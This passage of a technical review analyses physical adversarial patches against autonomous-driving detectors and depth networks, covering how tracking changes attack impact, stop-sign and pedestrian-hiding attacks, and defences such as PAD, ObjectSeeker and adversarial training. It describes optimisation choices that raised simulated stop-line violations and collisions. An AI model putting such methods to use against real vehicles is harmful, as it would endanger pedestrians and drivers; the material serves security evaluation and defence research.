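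### Why a success rate per frame is not a collision risk

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian, its camera records 20 frames per second, and a patch makes the detector miss the pedestrian in 70% of frames. In the two seconds before it must start braking, the car covers about 28 m and its camera records 40 frames.

The tracker starts tracking an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after 40 consecutive misses. These settings come from a research tracker that *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used in one of its tests.

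If the errors are independent, the chance of a detection in any frame is $q=0.3$. Let $P_n$ be the probability that the first $n$ frames contain no run of four detections. Then $P_0$ to $P_3$ are 1, $P_4=1-q^4$, and for later frames

$$P_n=P_{n-1}-(1-q)\,q^4\,P_{n-5}$$

The subtracted term is the chance that the first such run ends at frame $n$. For that to happen, the detector must miss the pedestrian once and then detect them in the next four frames, with no earlier run of four. After 40 frames, $P_{40}\approx0.80$, so the pedestrian remains untracked in about 80% of approaches.

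Real errors are rarely independent, however. The table shows what happens when the same 70% of misses are distributed differently.

| How the misses occur | A new pedestrian is never tracked | An existing track is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 80% | Less than one in a million |
| In half-second blocks, each wholly missed or wholly detected | 24% | 24% |
| Over the whole approach, which is wholly missed or wholly detected | 70% | 70% |
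| In the first 28 frames, followed by 12 detections | 0% | 0% |

With half-second blocks, the pedestrian remains hidden only if the detector misses all four, which has a probability of $0.7^4\approx0.24$. Correlation groups both detections and misses into long runs. The runs of detections are long enough to start a track, so a new pedestrian is harder to keep untracked, while the runs of misses make an existing track much easier to remove.

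The tracker's settings matter too. If it drops an object after only six misses, as in the settings Wang and colleagues took from Baidu's Apollo, independent errors would remove an existing track at least once in about 83% of approaches, though the tracker could then start tracking the pedestrian again.

The same calculation applies to creation attacks. If a poster produces a false vehicle in 30% of frames, the vehicle enters the tracker in about 20% of approaches when errors are independent between frames, and in 76% when errors occur in half-second blocks.

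The chance of losing the pedestrian ranges from almost nothing to 80%, although the per-frame attack success rate is the same throughout. These percentages are not collision risks, because a collision also requires the pedestrian to be in the car's path, and other sensors or a human driver may still react.

### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues measured this gap using obstacle-attached patches, mainly on stop signs. They printed full-size signs and filmed them at the roadside from 45 m down to 4 m, then measured how often a detector found each sign in each of nine distance ranges. They tested five combinations of attack and detector.

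They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly removed detections at the measured rates. A tracker, Apollo's planner and controllers including one from OpenPilot handled the rest of the driving. They ran each combination ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph (about 40, 48 and 56 km/h). They report that none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line, although the strongest had an average success rate of 71.2% across the distance ranges.

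This is partly because many of the misses occurred too far away to matter. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still found one of the patched signs in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had picked up the sign before the car needed to brake.

The 71.2% figure is also misleading in itself, because it comes from YOLOv2, which never detected the ordinary sign beyond 20 m. Averaged the same way, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, so the patch raised the miss rate by less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

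Wang and colleagues then changed the optimisation to match how a sign appears to a moving car. If a sign of width $L$ is at distance $D$, its width in the image is $s=Lf/D$, where $f$ is the focal length. At speed $v$ and frame rate $\eta$, the number of frames recorded per unit of image size is

$$\frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}$$

Halving the sign's image size therefore quadruples this number. Earlier attacks used expectation over transformation (EoT) with all sizes equally likely. SysAdv instead sampled sizes from the $1/s^2$ distribution, where $s$ is the sign's image size, and concentrated on distances at which a missed detection could still affect braking.

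With these changes, the average violation rate rose from 0% to about 70% in the cases where the car had always stopped for an ordinary sign. On YOLOv2 at 25 mph, the car went from committing no violations to committing one in all ten runs. The average attack success rate rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%, but the rate within the distances that mattered for braking rose from 33.1% to 84.6% and predicted the car's behavior much better than the overall average did.

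The abstract's claim that no earlier attack affected the whole system is too broad, even within this study. With gentle braking and tracker settings from Autoware, another open-source driving system, an unmodified attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 50% of runs at 35 mph. Harder braking reduced this to zero. The simulated car also hit a pedestrian wearing an earlier adversarial T-shirt in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. SysAdv raised the average to 82%. The table of collision rates has no results for a plain shirt, so it doesn't show how many of these collisions the patterns caused.

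Wang and colleagues removed detections independently within each distance range, although consecutive errors on a real approach would tend to be related. This matters little where the detector almost always finds or almost always misses the sign, but it could change the result at intermediate detection rates. They left tests on commercial systems such as Tesla's to future work.

### Counting only complete misses

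Ordinary detection scores such as mAP can exaggerate an attack's effect even before tracking begins. A predicted box usually counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that a patch may shrink the box around a pedestrian or split it into several pieces. None of the boxes then counts as correct, so mAP falls. But the detector has still reported a person in roughly the right place, and a car would probably slow down.

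They therefore proposed the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), the share of images in which the patch hides at least one pedestrian. A pedestrian counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches them.

Whether a patch appears to transfer between models can depend on the score used. T-SEA, an earlier patch optimised on YOLOv2, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 53.39%, compared with 82.50% for a patch of random noise. By PASR, the two patches were almost equal, at 26.03% and 23.07%. Most of the apparent transfer in mAP therefore came from badly placed or duplicate boxes rather than from people the detector missed completely.

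PASR also needs a control, since random noise scored between 16% and 23% on eight detectors. In a crowd, the whole image counts as a success if one person is hidden, but a missed pedestrian counts as detected if a neighbour's box overlaps them. For a road patch meant to affect several people, a count of how many the detector missed completely, with and without the patch, would be more informative.

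Cao and colleagues also optimised their own patch on one detector, using everyday photographs of people. On seven driving datasets, its PASR on other detectors averaged over 54%, so this obstacle-attached patch transferred to new scenes and new models.

In a physical test, a car approached a standing pedestrian who wore the patch on their chest, at about 7 km/h, while a phone recorded video at 30 frames per second. The longest unbroken period without a detection was 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, for this patch and between 5 and 12 frames for three earlier patches. This measure is more useful than an average because a tracker responds to consecutive misses.

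The gap was long because the car was moving slowly. It occurred over roughly the last 4 m, which a car at 50 km/h would cover in about nine frames. At 7 km/h, a car can brake to a stop in well under a metre, so a system that had detected the pedestrian just before the gap should have been able to stop. The test used a small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, and nothing in the car acted on its output.

### One patch from many viewpoints

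*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs a real scene in 3D from photographs taken at many positions, because filming every possible approach to a patch would take too long. It optimises a patch for one view and fixes it to an object in the reconstruction. Rendering the scene from new viewpoints then shows where the attack succeeds.

They call the set of conditions in which it succeeds the patch's operational envelope:

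$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta : S(\theta)=1\}$$

Here $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and lens, $\Theta$ is the range tested, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack works under those conditions. Unlike a single average, the envelope shows whether the attack succeeds where it could affect a driving decision.

To check AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including traffic signs, a book and a laptop. They took an average of about 305 photographs per scene and compared an image classifier's errors on these with its errors on AdvScene's rendered images from matching viewpoints. The attack succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs and 45.96% of the rendered images. When they instead pasted a geometrically transformed patch onto the image, the rate was 51.72%.

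The pasted patch was particularly misleading from less than a metre away and at angles above 45°, where it predicted a success rate of 59.85% but the physical patch succeeded in only 0.19% of cases. AdvScene predicted 0%. This is good reason to distrust tests that paste a patch into an image without modelling the surface it lies on. The AdvRM and poster studies avoided the crudest form of this error by drawing their patterns in perspective on the road.

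Yuan and Zhang put AdvScene's agreement with the photographs at 99.30%, but that figure compares overall averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Beyond 3 m, AdvScene predicted success rates of 42.17% and 34.79% in the two angle ranges tested, while the physical rates were 24.70% and 20.24%. AdvScene was therefore least accurate at the longer distances, which matter most for driving.

They also applied it to 28 street scenes from the Waymo dataset, placing patches on traffic signs to hide the signs from two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Here they subtracted the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one, a correction that would have reduced the 71.2% in the YOLOv2 stop-sign test to 4.8%. The patches worked best near the view they were made for, and their effect was uneven on either side of it because a passing car sees a roadside sign from a changing angle. The two detectors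 also failed under different conditions, so detectors that perform equally on one photograph might not do so along a road.

In separate tests on everyday objects, patches made without EoT worked almost only near their original view. Randomly changing perspective, size and rotation during optimisation considerably widened the range of views from which patches worked, but adding only blur and camera noise did not. This supports the emphasis on accurate geometry in the manhole and poster studies.

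AdvScene covers only fixed patches attached to objects in mostly static scenes. Testing a road patch the same way would also require moving the traffic, because the patch's envelope depends on the positions of both the camera and each obstacle.

### Transfer to a detector left out of the optimisation

One way to improve transfer across models is to optimise a patch on several detectors together. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, which combines the losses from two detectors and adjusts the weight of each during optimisation. A program then places the finished patch at the centre of every target object.

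The main patch was optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so SSD was the only one of the three tested detectors left out of the optimisation. A comparison of other detector pairs adds two more tests on left-out detectors. The table gives mAP on the COCO photographs; a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Detector left out | Plain white patch | Patch from the other two detectors | Patch from all three |
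|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 52.07% | 32.08% | 30.65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.61% | 33.87% | 29.40% |
| YOLOv5 | 53.75% | 28.15% | 22.91% |

When a detector was left out of the optimisation, the patches kept between 72% and 93% of the effect they had with it included, measured against the white patch. They transferred much better than AdvRM's patches did, even when AdvRM's were optimised on several networks.

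The difference doesn't show that the AdvAD method would solve the problem for road patches. Its patch covers the middle of each object, which any detector must use, while a road patch relies on how a particular network uses the surroundings. The COCO results come from everyday photographs rather than driving scenes. Zhu and colleagues also report "high attack success rates" in physical tests, but for both these and their CARLA tests they provide only example images, without success rates.

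### Moving traffic, commercial vehicles and real incidents

In closed-loop driving, the car acts on what its software perceives, and its movement changes the next camera image. A road patch has succeeded in a closed-loop test with moving traffic, but only in simulation and against lane centring, where the Dirty Road Patch steered a car into an oncoming truck. Wong and colleagues also used road patches to stop cars in the CARLA simulator, but those patches did not attack obstacle detection or depth estimation.

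The closest tests on commercial vehicles also concerned steering. Tencent's stickers misled Tesla's Autopilot, but the Dirty Road study fed false lane-detection outputs to a Toyota Camry instead of placing a patch on the road.

None of the published tests of the six attacks in the first table used closed-loop driving or a commercial vehicle's own driving system. Cheng and colleagues say they used a tripod instead of a real car to reduce the danger to their volunteers. A simulator would avoid that danger, and they could have extended their CARLA test to include braking.

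Researchers have tested other visual attacks on complete driving models. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one using CARLA and a small-scale car, but the attack pattern appeared on a screen carried by another vehicle.

The papers on the six attacks report no incident in which a patch affected ordinary traffic. But they describe the teams' own experiments, so they can't show whether anyone has used such a patch on a public road.

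## Defences that find, mask or bound the effect of a patch

A patch works only while the camera can see it, so a defence can look for it in the image. Some defences find the patch and erase it before the detector runs. Others run the detector on many partly covered copies of the image, so that at least one copy shows the obstacle without the patch. Most of the tests described here used patches on people or in everyday photographs, and only one study tried defences against patterns on a road.

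### Finding and erasing a patch

A defence trained on known patches can miss new kinds. In *PAD* (CVPR 2024), Jing, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for two properties they expected in every patch: content unrelated to its surroundings, and image quality that differs from that of the surroundings because the patch was made separately.

To measure how closely an area is related to its surroundings, PAD slides a small window across the image and calculates the mutual information between each window $A$ and its neighbour $B$:

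$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the pixels in $A$, and $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $B$ is known. If a window contains part of a patch, its pixels should be hard to predict from neighbouring windows. To find differences in quality, PAD recompresses the image as a JPEG at several settings and measures how much each pixel changes. An area with a different compression history should change by a different amount.

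PAD combines the two maps with equal weight, keeps the highest-scoring fifth of the image and removes scattered specks. A general segmentation network, the Segment Anything Model, divides the image into regions. PAD then blacks out every region at least half covered by the remaining high-scoring areas. The procedure requires no examples of patches.

The mutual-information score may work poorly on roads. It can't exceed the uncertainty in either window, so two neighbouring stretches of plain tarmac score low even though they belong together. The paper's formulas also keep the windows with the highest mutual information, which is the opposite of the method it explains, so a step may be missing.

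Jing and colleagues tested PAD on 288 photographs of people. In one test, they put DPatch in the top-left corner of each image, and in others they put patches on the people. The table compares PAD with SAC, an earlier defence whose segmentation network was trained on noise-like patches. The scores are mAP, and the columns for natural-looking patches give averages over six designs.

| Defence | Faster R-CNN, corner patch | Faster R-CNN, natural-looking patches on people | YOLOv5s, corner patch | YOLOv5s, natural-looking patches on people |
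|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 65.2% | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 66.4% | 92.1% | 39.3% |
| PAD | 96.3% | 83.5% | 93.0% | 62.9% |

Of these tests, the corner test most resembles a road patch attack, because erasing the patch usually leaves the people intact. It was also an easy test, as SAC and two other earlier defences restored most of the score too, probably because DPatch looks like noise. The natural-looking patches were harder to find. On Faster R-CNN, PAD located 31% to 81% of them, depending on the design.

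PAD changed the mAP of the three detectors by less than half a percentage point on unpatched photographs. These photographs show people rather than driving scenes, so the result doesn't indicate how often PAD would erase a real arrow or pedestrian crossing.

PAD also did well on APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs that each contain a printed patch meant to make a detector report an absent object. PAD reduced the attack success rate to 2.27%. SAC's rate was only 0.1 percentage points lower, even though SAC had been trained on patches from this dataset. The printed patches serve the same purpose as a road poster, but they were photographed in ordinary indoor and outdoor scenes.

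Printing a patch largely removes one of PAD's two signals, the difference in compression between the patch and its surroundings, because a camera records both in the same photograph. Jing and colleagues expect the other signal, mutual information, to matter more in this case. On a road, PAD would then depend mainly on mutual information, which has trouble with plain tarmac.

### Natural-looking patches and attackers who adapt

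*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, CVPR 2024) trains a network to find natural-looking patches. It distinguishes a patch's "aggressive" features, which cause the attack, from the natural features that disguise it. During training, a loss brings the features of normal images closer to those of specially aligned images, so that the network learns the aggressive features. At inference, the network suppresses the natural features.

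The NAPGuard paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 60.24% over earlier methods in detecting such patches. This score measures patch detection, not whether a driving detector would find the hidden pedestrian after another program had erased the patch.

NutNet, another defence from the same year, also aims to detect creation attacks. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), which introduced it, points out that most earlier defences worked only against hiding attacks. The paper tested NutNet with six detectors, but it defines a hiding attack as one with the patch on the target object. This definition excludes a road patch that hides someone nearby.

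*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) re-evaluated several of these defences, including NAPGuard, NutNet and DIFFender, which uses an image-generating model to locate and repair the patch. According to the study's supplement, DIFFender's public code was incomplete, so the team rebuilt it from the paper and the available parts. The rebuilt version's results may therefore differ from those of the original.

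A defence that finds existing patches may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker can add the defence's score to the optimisation and look for a pattern that fools the detector and evades the defence. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, note that this kind of adaptation has broken many patch defences for image classifiers. The main PAD paper reports no attack optimised to get past PAD, so its results apply only to attackers who didn't plan for the defence.

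### Detection with a guarantee

ObjectSeeker (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023) avoids this problem because it does not try to find the patch. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it covers one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. With $k$ lines in each direction, this produces $4k$ covered images, or 120 at the default of $k = 30$.

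ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the original image. It discards a box from a covered image as a duplicate if more than 60% of that box lies inside an original box of the same class. It groups the remaining boxes that largely overlap, merges each group into one box, and adds the merged boxes to the original detections. When a patch hides a pedestrian in the original image, the pedestrian has no original box, so ObjectSeeker keeps the pedestrian's boxes from the covered images.

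The guarantee comes from the covered images that exclude the whole patch, because the detector's output on them can't depend on the patch's colours, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The attacker could still try to create a false box in the original image that absorbs the correct one. But the false box would have to cover more than 60% of the correct box and have the same class, so it would usually mark part of the pedestrian anyway.

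Let $b$ be the object's true box and $b_m$ a box that the detector finds in a patch-free covered image. Vertical bars mean area, $b_m\setminus b$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the true box, and $\tau=0.6$ is the limit for discarding duplicates. The box is safe if

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b|}{|b|}>T$$

The left side is a lower limit on how much of the object the final output covers, and $T$ is the share required. A separate program certifies an object only if, for every patch position the attacker could use, it finds a safe box in a covered image that excludes the patch.

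### A pedestrian above a road patch

Suppose an image is 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high, with three lines in each direction. A pedestrian's box runs from 640 to 720 pixels across and from 300 to 560 pixels down. A road patch runs from 400 to 800 across and from 620 to 760 down, so it lies just below the pedestrian's feet.

| Line | Side to cover to exclude the patch | What remains of the pedestrian |
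|---|---|---|
| Vertical, at 300 | Right | Nothing |
| Vertical, at 600 | Neither, because the line crosses the patch | – |
| Vertical, at 900 | Left | Nothing |
| Horizontal, at 200 | Lower | Nothing |
| Horizontal, at 400 | Lower | The top 38% |
| Horizontal, at 600 | Lower | Everything |

Covering everything below the line at 600 removes the patch and leaves the whole pedestrian visible. If the detector then draws a perfect box, the left side of the condition is 0.6 and the box is safe.

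If the patch is extended upwards until its top edge is at 570, the line at 600 crosses it. Only the line at 400 still helps, and the detector must recognise the pedestrian from the top 38% of the body. A box that exactly fits the visible part gives $0.6\times100/260\approx0.23$, which is still above zero. With 30 horizontal lines instead of three, one would fall at 546 and leave about 95% of the pedestrian uncovered.

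### Where a road patch falls

Xiang and colleagues divide patch positions into three groups. An overlapping patch has at least one pixel inside the object's box. A far patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's height and width, and a close patch is anywhere in between.

A patch on the road between the car and an obstacle appears below the obstacle in the image, so it is usually close to the obstacle or far from it rather than overlapping it. AdvRM's patches were close because they ended where the obstacle began. A patch in the lane could be far from a pedestrian at the kerb. If "far" requires both a horizontal and a vertical gap, as the wording of the definition suggests, a patch directly below an obstacle is always close. A patch can still overlap a pedestrian who stands on it or walks between it and the camera.

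On the KITTI driving images, Xiang and colleagues certified objects against one square patch covering 1% of the image. They set $T=0$, so a predicted box only had to overlap some part of the object and have the correct class.

| Detector | Far patch | Close patch | Overlapping patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| Swin | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

These are the shares of all labelled vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists that no patch in the group could hide. Xiang and colleagues used a confidence setting at which the detector found 80% of objects in unpatched images. The 82.3% can exceed that 80% because only the ordinary test requires an accurate box. On the everyday photographs in COCO, YOLOR's rates were lower for far patches (41.5%) and close ones (28.8%) but higher for overlapping ones (15.5%).

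A road patch may cover more than 1% of the image. For example, a 2 m by 4 m poster on the road, from 7 to 11 m away, would cover about 2% of a 1,600 by 900 pixel image if the camera were 1.5 m above the road and had a focal length of 1,250 pixels. The larger size should make little difference, because the far and close rates on the Pascal VOC photographs hardly changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image.

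The difference between close and overlapping patches suggests that road patches are easier to defend against than a patch on a pedestrian's coat, which overlaps the pedestrian and so falls in the hardest group. Even so, about half of the KITTI objects had no guarantee against a close patch. An attacker could not necessarily hide all of them, because the certificate is a conservative lower bound. Small objects were also harder to certify in the VOC tests, and a distant pedestrian is small in the image.

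A car could not check the certificate while driving, because the calculation needs the true boxes. The rates measure how well the defence works on a labelled dataset, but they don't show which pedestrians on a particular street are protected.

### The cost of running the detector many times

ObjectSeeker barely affects accuracy on images without a patch. On KITTI, YOLOR's average precision fell from 93.2% to 92.9%, and Swin's from 89.5% to 89.4%. The main drawback is the extra computation it requires.

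With ten lines in each direction and images 1,280 pixels in size, one workstation graphics processor took 771 ms per image. A car at 50 km/h would travel almost 11 m in that time. Eight processors reduced the time to 117 ms, and shrinking the images to 640 pixels reduced it to 40 ms, or 25 images per second. At 640 pixels, the certified rate for far patches on VOC fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but at 320 pixels it dropped to 41.2%.

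The 40 ms figure is for a single camera, and many cars have several. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some frames. That would save time but leave the other frames without a guarantee, and a tracker might still drop the pedestrian if the protected frames were too far apart.

### Failures outside the certificate

ObjectSeeker's certificate covers only hiding attacks. The defence keeps every box from the original image, so it cannot reject a ghost vehicle created by a road poster. It could also add more false boxes from masked copies of the image that still contain the poster.

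This may help explain why ObjectSeeker did badly in Jing and colleagues' tests. With the larger corner patch, it raised Faster R-CNN's mAP only from 3.84% to 4.61%. They attribute its poor results to its restriction to hiding attacks and to the presence of several patches, but the corner test used one patch. The metric may also have contributed, because mAP penalises false and badly fitting boxes, while the certificate requires only that some box of the right class touches the object. The low score is therefore compatible with the certificate, but it shows how weak the certified guarantee is.

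With $T=0$, even a box covering the entire image would satisfy the condition. Xiang and colleagues also built a version that applies the usual overlap test for a correct detection. It worked only for far patches. On VOC with YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of objects, compared with 58.9% under the looser rule.

A 2D box doesn't include distance, so the certificate doesn't cover depth errors either. ObjectSeeker could correctly report a pedestrian while a separate depth network placed them at 25 m instead of 12 m. The certificate also doesn't cover the position of a 3D box. A BEV detector may combine six camera images, and the published tests don't show how masking parts of them would affect its output.

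The main certificate also assumes a single patch. Xiang and colleagues also tried two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, which required combinations of two masks. They checked only 200 VOC images and a small sample of the possible positions. The certified rates were 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for overlapping ones. An attack with many objects, such as SABER's 15 cylinders, is well beyond what they tested.

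### Defences tried on road posters

The AdvRoad study is the only one here that tested defences against patterns drawn on the road.

| Defence | Patches in the tests | Road patches | Attackers who know the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | On people, in image corners and in everyday scenes | No | No test in the main results |
| ObjectSeeker | One patch at every allowed position, by calculation | Only as positions in the image | Covered, for hiding attacks |
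| Retraining the detector | AdvPoster and AdvRoad | Yes | Unclear |
| Finding and masking posters | AdvPoster and AdvRoad | Yes | Unclear |

Wang and colleagues briefly retrained the detectors on images that included the posters. AdvPoster, the single fixed pattern, then succeeded in less than 2% of placements, which is close to the rate with no poster. Before retraining, it had succeeded in 91.0% on BEVDet-R50. AdvRoad's varied, road-like posters still succeeded in about 20%, compared with 62.6% on BEVDet-R50 before retraining.

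AdvPoster was the stronger attack on an unprepared detector, but AdvRoad was stronger once the detector had been retrained. Wang and colleagues say this is because AdvRoad's posters differ from one another and look like the road. The experiment changed both properties together. Testing many different vivid posters, or a single poster that resembles tarmac, would show which property matters more.

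The comparison may also favour AdvRoad. The paper doesn't specify whether AdvRoad's search for each scene used gradients from the original detector or the retrained one. If it used the retrained one, only AdvRoad could be adapted to the defence. A new AdvPoster optimised against the retrained detector might do much better than 2%. Wang and colleagues also don't report how retraining affected accuracy on ordinary streets.

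The 20% is a considerable improvement in any case. A flat photograph of a vehicle fooled the original, undefended BEVDet-R50 in 30.4% of placements, which is more often than AdvRoad fooled the retrained detectors.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues trained a small segmentation network to find the posters, then masked the areas it marked before running BEVDet-R50. They report that AdvRoad resisted this defence better than AdvPoster, and again attribute this to AdvRoad's variety and its resemblance to the road. PAD also had more difficulty with natural-looking patches, although those patches were on people.

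### What masking removes from a road

Erasing a road patch from an image can leave a pedestrian fully visible, whereas erasing a patch on the pedestrian's coat also erases part of the pedestrian. However, erasing a road patch removes part of the road, which other parts of the driving system may need.

Real roads have many bounded patterns that differ from their surroundings, such as arrows, crossings, repairs and manhole covers. AdvRM and the adversarial manhole cover imitate some of these. A defence sensitive enough to find the imitations may also erase real markings that lane keeping depends on. None of the tests described here measured this error on driving images.

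How a defence fills the masked area also matters. PAD uses black pixels, which could mislead a depth network. In van Dijk and de Croon's experiments, MonoDepth treated an artificial shape with a thick black lower edge much like a real obstacle. If a pedestrian stood 12 m away and PAD blacked out the road between 8 and 12 m, the network might take the near edge of the black area as the point where the pedestrian meets the ground and place them at 8 m. That error is safer than placing them at 30 m, but it could still cause unnecessary braking. An attacker who knew about the defence could use a conspicuous pattern to trigger the masking.

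Filling the area with road texture would avoid the black edge. But if the filling covered the pedestrian's feet or shadow, it could remove the contact cue that MonoDepth relied on. Newer depth networks may be less sensitive to losing that cue. Nobody appears to have tested either kind of filling on a depth network attacked by a road patch.

ObjectSeeker's method would be difficult to adapt to depth for a similar reason. In the worked example, the view that excluded the patch also excluded most of the road in front of the pedestrian, leaving only a narrow strip below the feet. A 2D detector can still recognise the body, but a depth network may need the missing road to judge how far away the pedestrian is. Combining the views is also harder, because a depth map must give each pixel a single distance, whereas detection needs only one correct box among many. A program could choose the shortest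 distance predicted in any view, which would limit attacks that make obstacles look farther away if the patch-free view was accurate. But it would also accept every false short distance caused by a pattern such as the manhole cover.

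## Defences by training, architecture and cross-checking

Erasing an adversarial patch on the road can also erase parts of the road that a depth network needs. Other defences keep the whole image. Some change how the network learns or combines its inputs, and others compare its output with separate evidence, such as earlier frames, another sensor or the shape of the road.

### Training a depth network without measured distances

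Adversarial training corrects a network's errors on attacked images as it learns. This normally requires the correct answers, but Monodepth2 and similar networks learn from pairs of photographs without measured distances. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) train such networks adversarially without those measurements. The work extends their ICLR 2023 paper and defends against patterns on an obstacle that change its estimated distance.

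The ordinary training uses two views of a street, for example from two cameras side by side. The network predicts the depth of each pixel in the first view, and a program uses these depths to work out where the same points should appear in the second. It then rebuilds the first view from the second view's pixels. With side-by-side cameras, a point at distance $Z$ shifts between the views by

$$d=\frac{fB}{Z}$$

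where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. The cameras that recorded KITTI were 0.54 m apart. If $f$ is 1,000, a car 12 m away shifts by 45 pixels. If the network places it at 30 m, the program expects a shift of only 18 pixels and copies the wrong part of the street, which distorts the rebuilt image.

To turn this into adversarial training, the team pasted a flat picture of a car into both views, at the positions where the cameras would have recorded it. They then added an adversarial pattern to the car in the first view and gave that image to the network. In simplified form, the training solves

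$$\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname{pe}\big(I_t,\ R(I_s,D_\theta(I'_t))\big)$$

Here $I_t$ is the first view without the pattern, $I'_t$ is the same view with it, and $I_s$ is the second view. $D_\theta$ is the depth network, $R$ rebuilds the first view from the second, and $\operatorname{pe}$ measures the difference between two images. The pattern appears only in the network's input, so the network has to predict the right depth despite the pattern for $R$ to rebuild the clean view accurately.

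The program limited how many of the car's pixels the pattern could change, but not how much it could change each one. Much adversarial training instead makes faint changes to every pixel, which resemble a patch less closely.

### How far the protection extends

After the training, an attack that changed a tenth of the car's pixels caused an average error of 0.25 m on Monodepth2, down from 6.08 m. The mean error on ordinary KITTI images hardly changed, rising from 2.13 m to 2.16 m. The training used no measured distances, and a version that did use them was less robust, with an error of 0.75 m under the same attack.

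The protection was weaker against strong attacks that changed every pixel of the car, where the error fell from 17.1 m to 3.46 m. It was also weaker on objects that had not appeared in training. The table gives the error caused by changing a tenth of each object's pixels.

| Object | Ordinary Monodepth2 | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Black SUV, used in training | 6.08 m | 0.25 m |
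| Blue saloon | 4.26 m | 0.65 m |
| White saloon | 4.26 m | 1.41 m |
| Grey SUV | 6.38 m | 1.57 m |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m |

The remaining error was about three to six times as large on the new objects. The team tested no pedestrians or cyclists, so it is unclear how well the protection extends to the varied traffic that an obstacle-independent patch can affect.

None of these tests placed a patch on the road or any other surface beside an obstacle. The closest experiment used indoor photographs and confined the attack to a square in the middle of each scene. Adversarial training lowered the error from 3.87 m to 0.16 m. However, the paper gives only one error figure for each attack and does not separate the error inside the square from the error on the surrounding objects, which a road patch is meant to affect.

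Another experiment suggests that the position of the patterns during training matters. When the team added patterns directly to the street photographs instead of to a pasted car, the resulting network was less robust to attacks on cars, with an error of 0.82 m instead of 0.25 m. Conversely, a network trained with patterns on vehicles might still make large errors when the pattern is on the road.

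The same training method could address this by leaving the pasted obstacle clean and putting the pattern on the road in front of it. The rebuilt image would still show whether the obstacle's depth was right. This would directly test the method against the AdvRM patch by Liu and colleagues.

Cheng and colleagues also filmed a real car carrying their 2022 patch. The patch left a hole in the original network's depth map, and the hole disappeared after adversarial training. They show example frames but no average error. Adversarial training also worked on DepthHints and Manydepth. But all three networks date from 2019 to 2021, and the study includes no depth foundation model.

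### Training a detector to use less context

A more direct way to defend detectors against distant patches is to reduce the influence of an object's surroundings. Saha and colleagues report that limiting a detector's use of spatial context during training made it more robust to patches that don't overlap the objects they hide.

The idea can be expressed with gradients. Let $s$ be the detector's score for an object with box $b$, and $x_j$ the value of pixel $j$. The share of the score's sensitivity that lies outside the box is

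$$R=\frac{\sum_{j\notin b}\left|\partial s/\partial x_j\right|}{\sum_j\left|\partial s/\partial x_j\right|}$$

A training program could add $R$ to the detector's ordinary loss, so that the detector learns to rely less on objects' surroundings to find them. But a low $R$ wouldn't guarantee protection, because $R$ measures only the response to small changes.

Using less context can also reduce accuracy, since the surroundings help a detector recognise small or partly hidden objects. In the corner-patch tests, the version of YOLOv2 with a smaller receptive field resisted the patch but was less accurate on unpatched images. That version had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by limiting context through training alone.

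This defence addresses hiding attacks in which the patch lies outside the object it hides. Saha and colleagues developed it against patches at a fixed position in the image, not road patterns. It should do little against creation attacks, because a poster puts the false evidence in the same place as the false vehicle. It would also suit depth networks poorly, since they may need the road to locate where an obstacle touches the ground.

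### A detector that changes with every frame

A trained network normally keeps the same weights, so an attacker who obtains a copy can optimise a patch against it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, made this harder by generating new versions of a detector for each frame. If $\Theta$ is a layer's original weight matrix, the new weights are

$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA$$

A small network turns random numbers into $A$ and $B$, two narrow matrices whose product has the same size as $\Theta$. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, $\Theta$ contains 262,144 weights, but $A$ and $B$ together contain only 4,096 numbers at the setting Wu and colleagues chose. Generating so few numbers makes it practical to produce several detectors while driving.

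During training, one loss rewards accurate detection and another penalises similarity between the generated weights. The training uses only ordinary images, so it doesn't depend on examples of patches.

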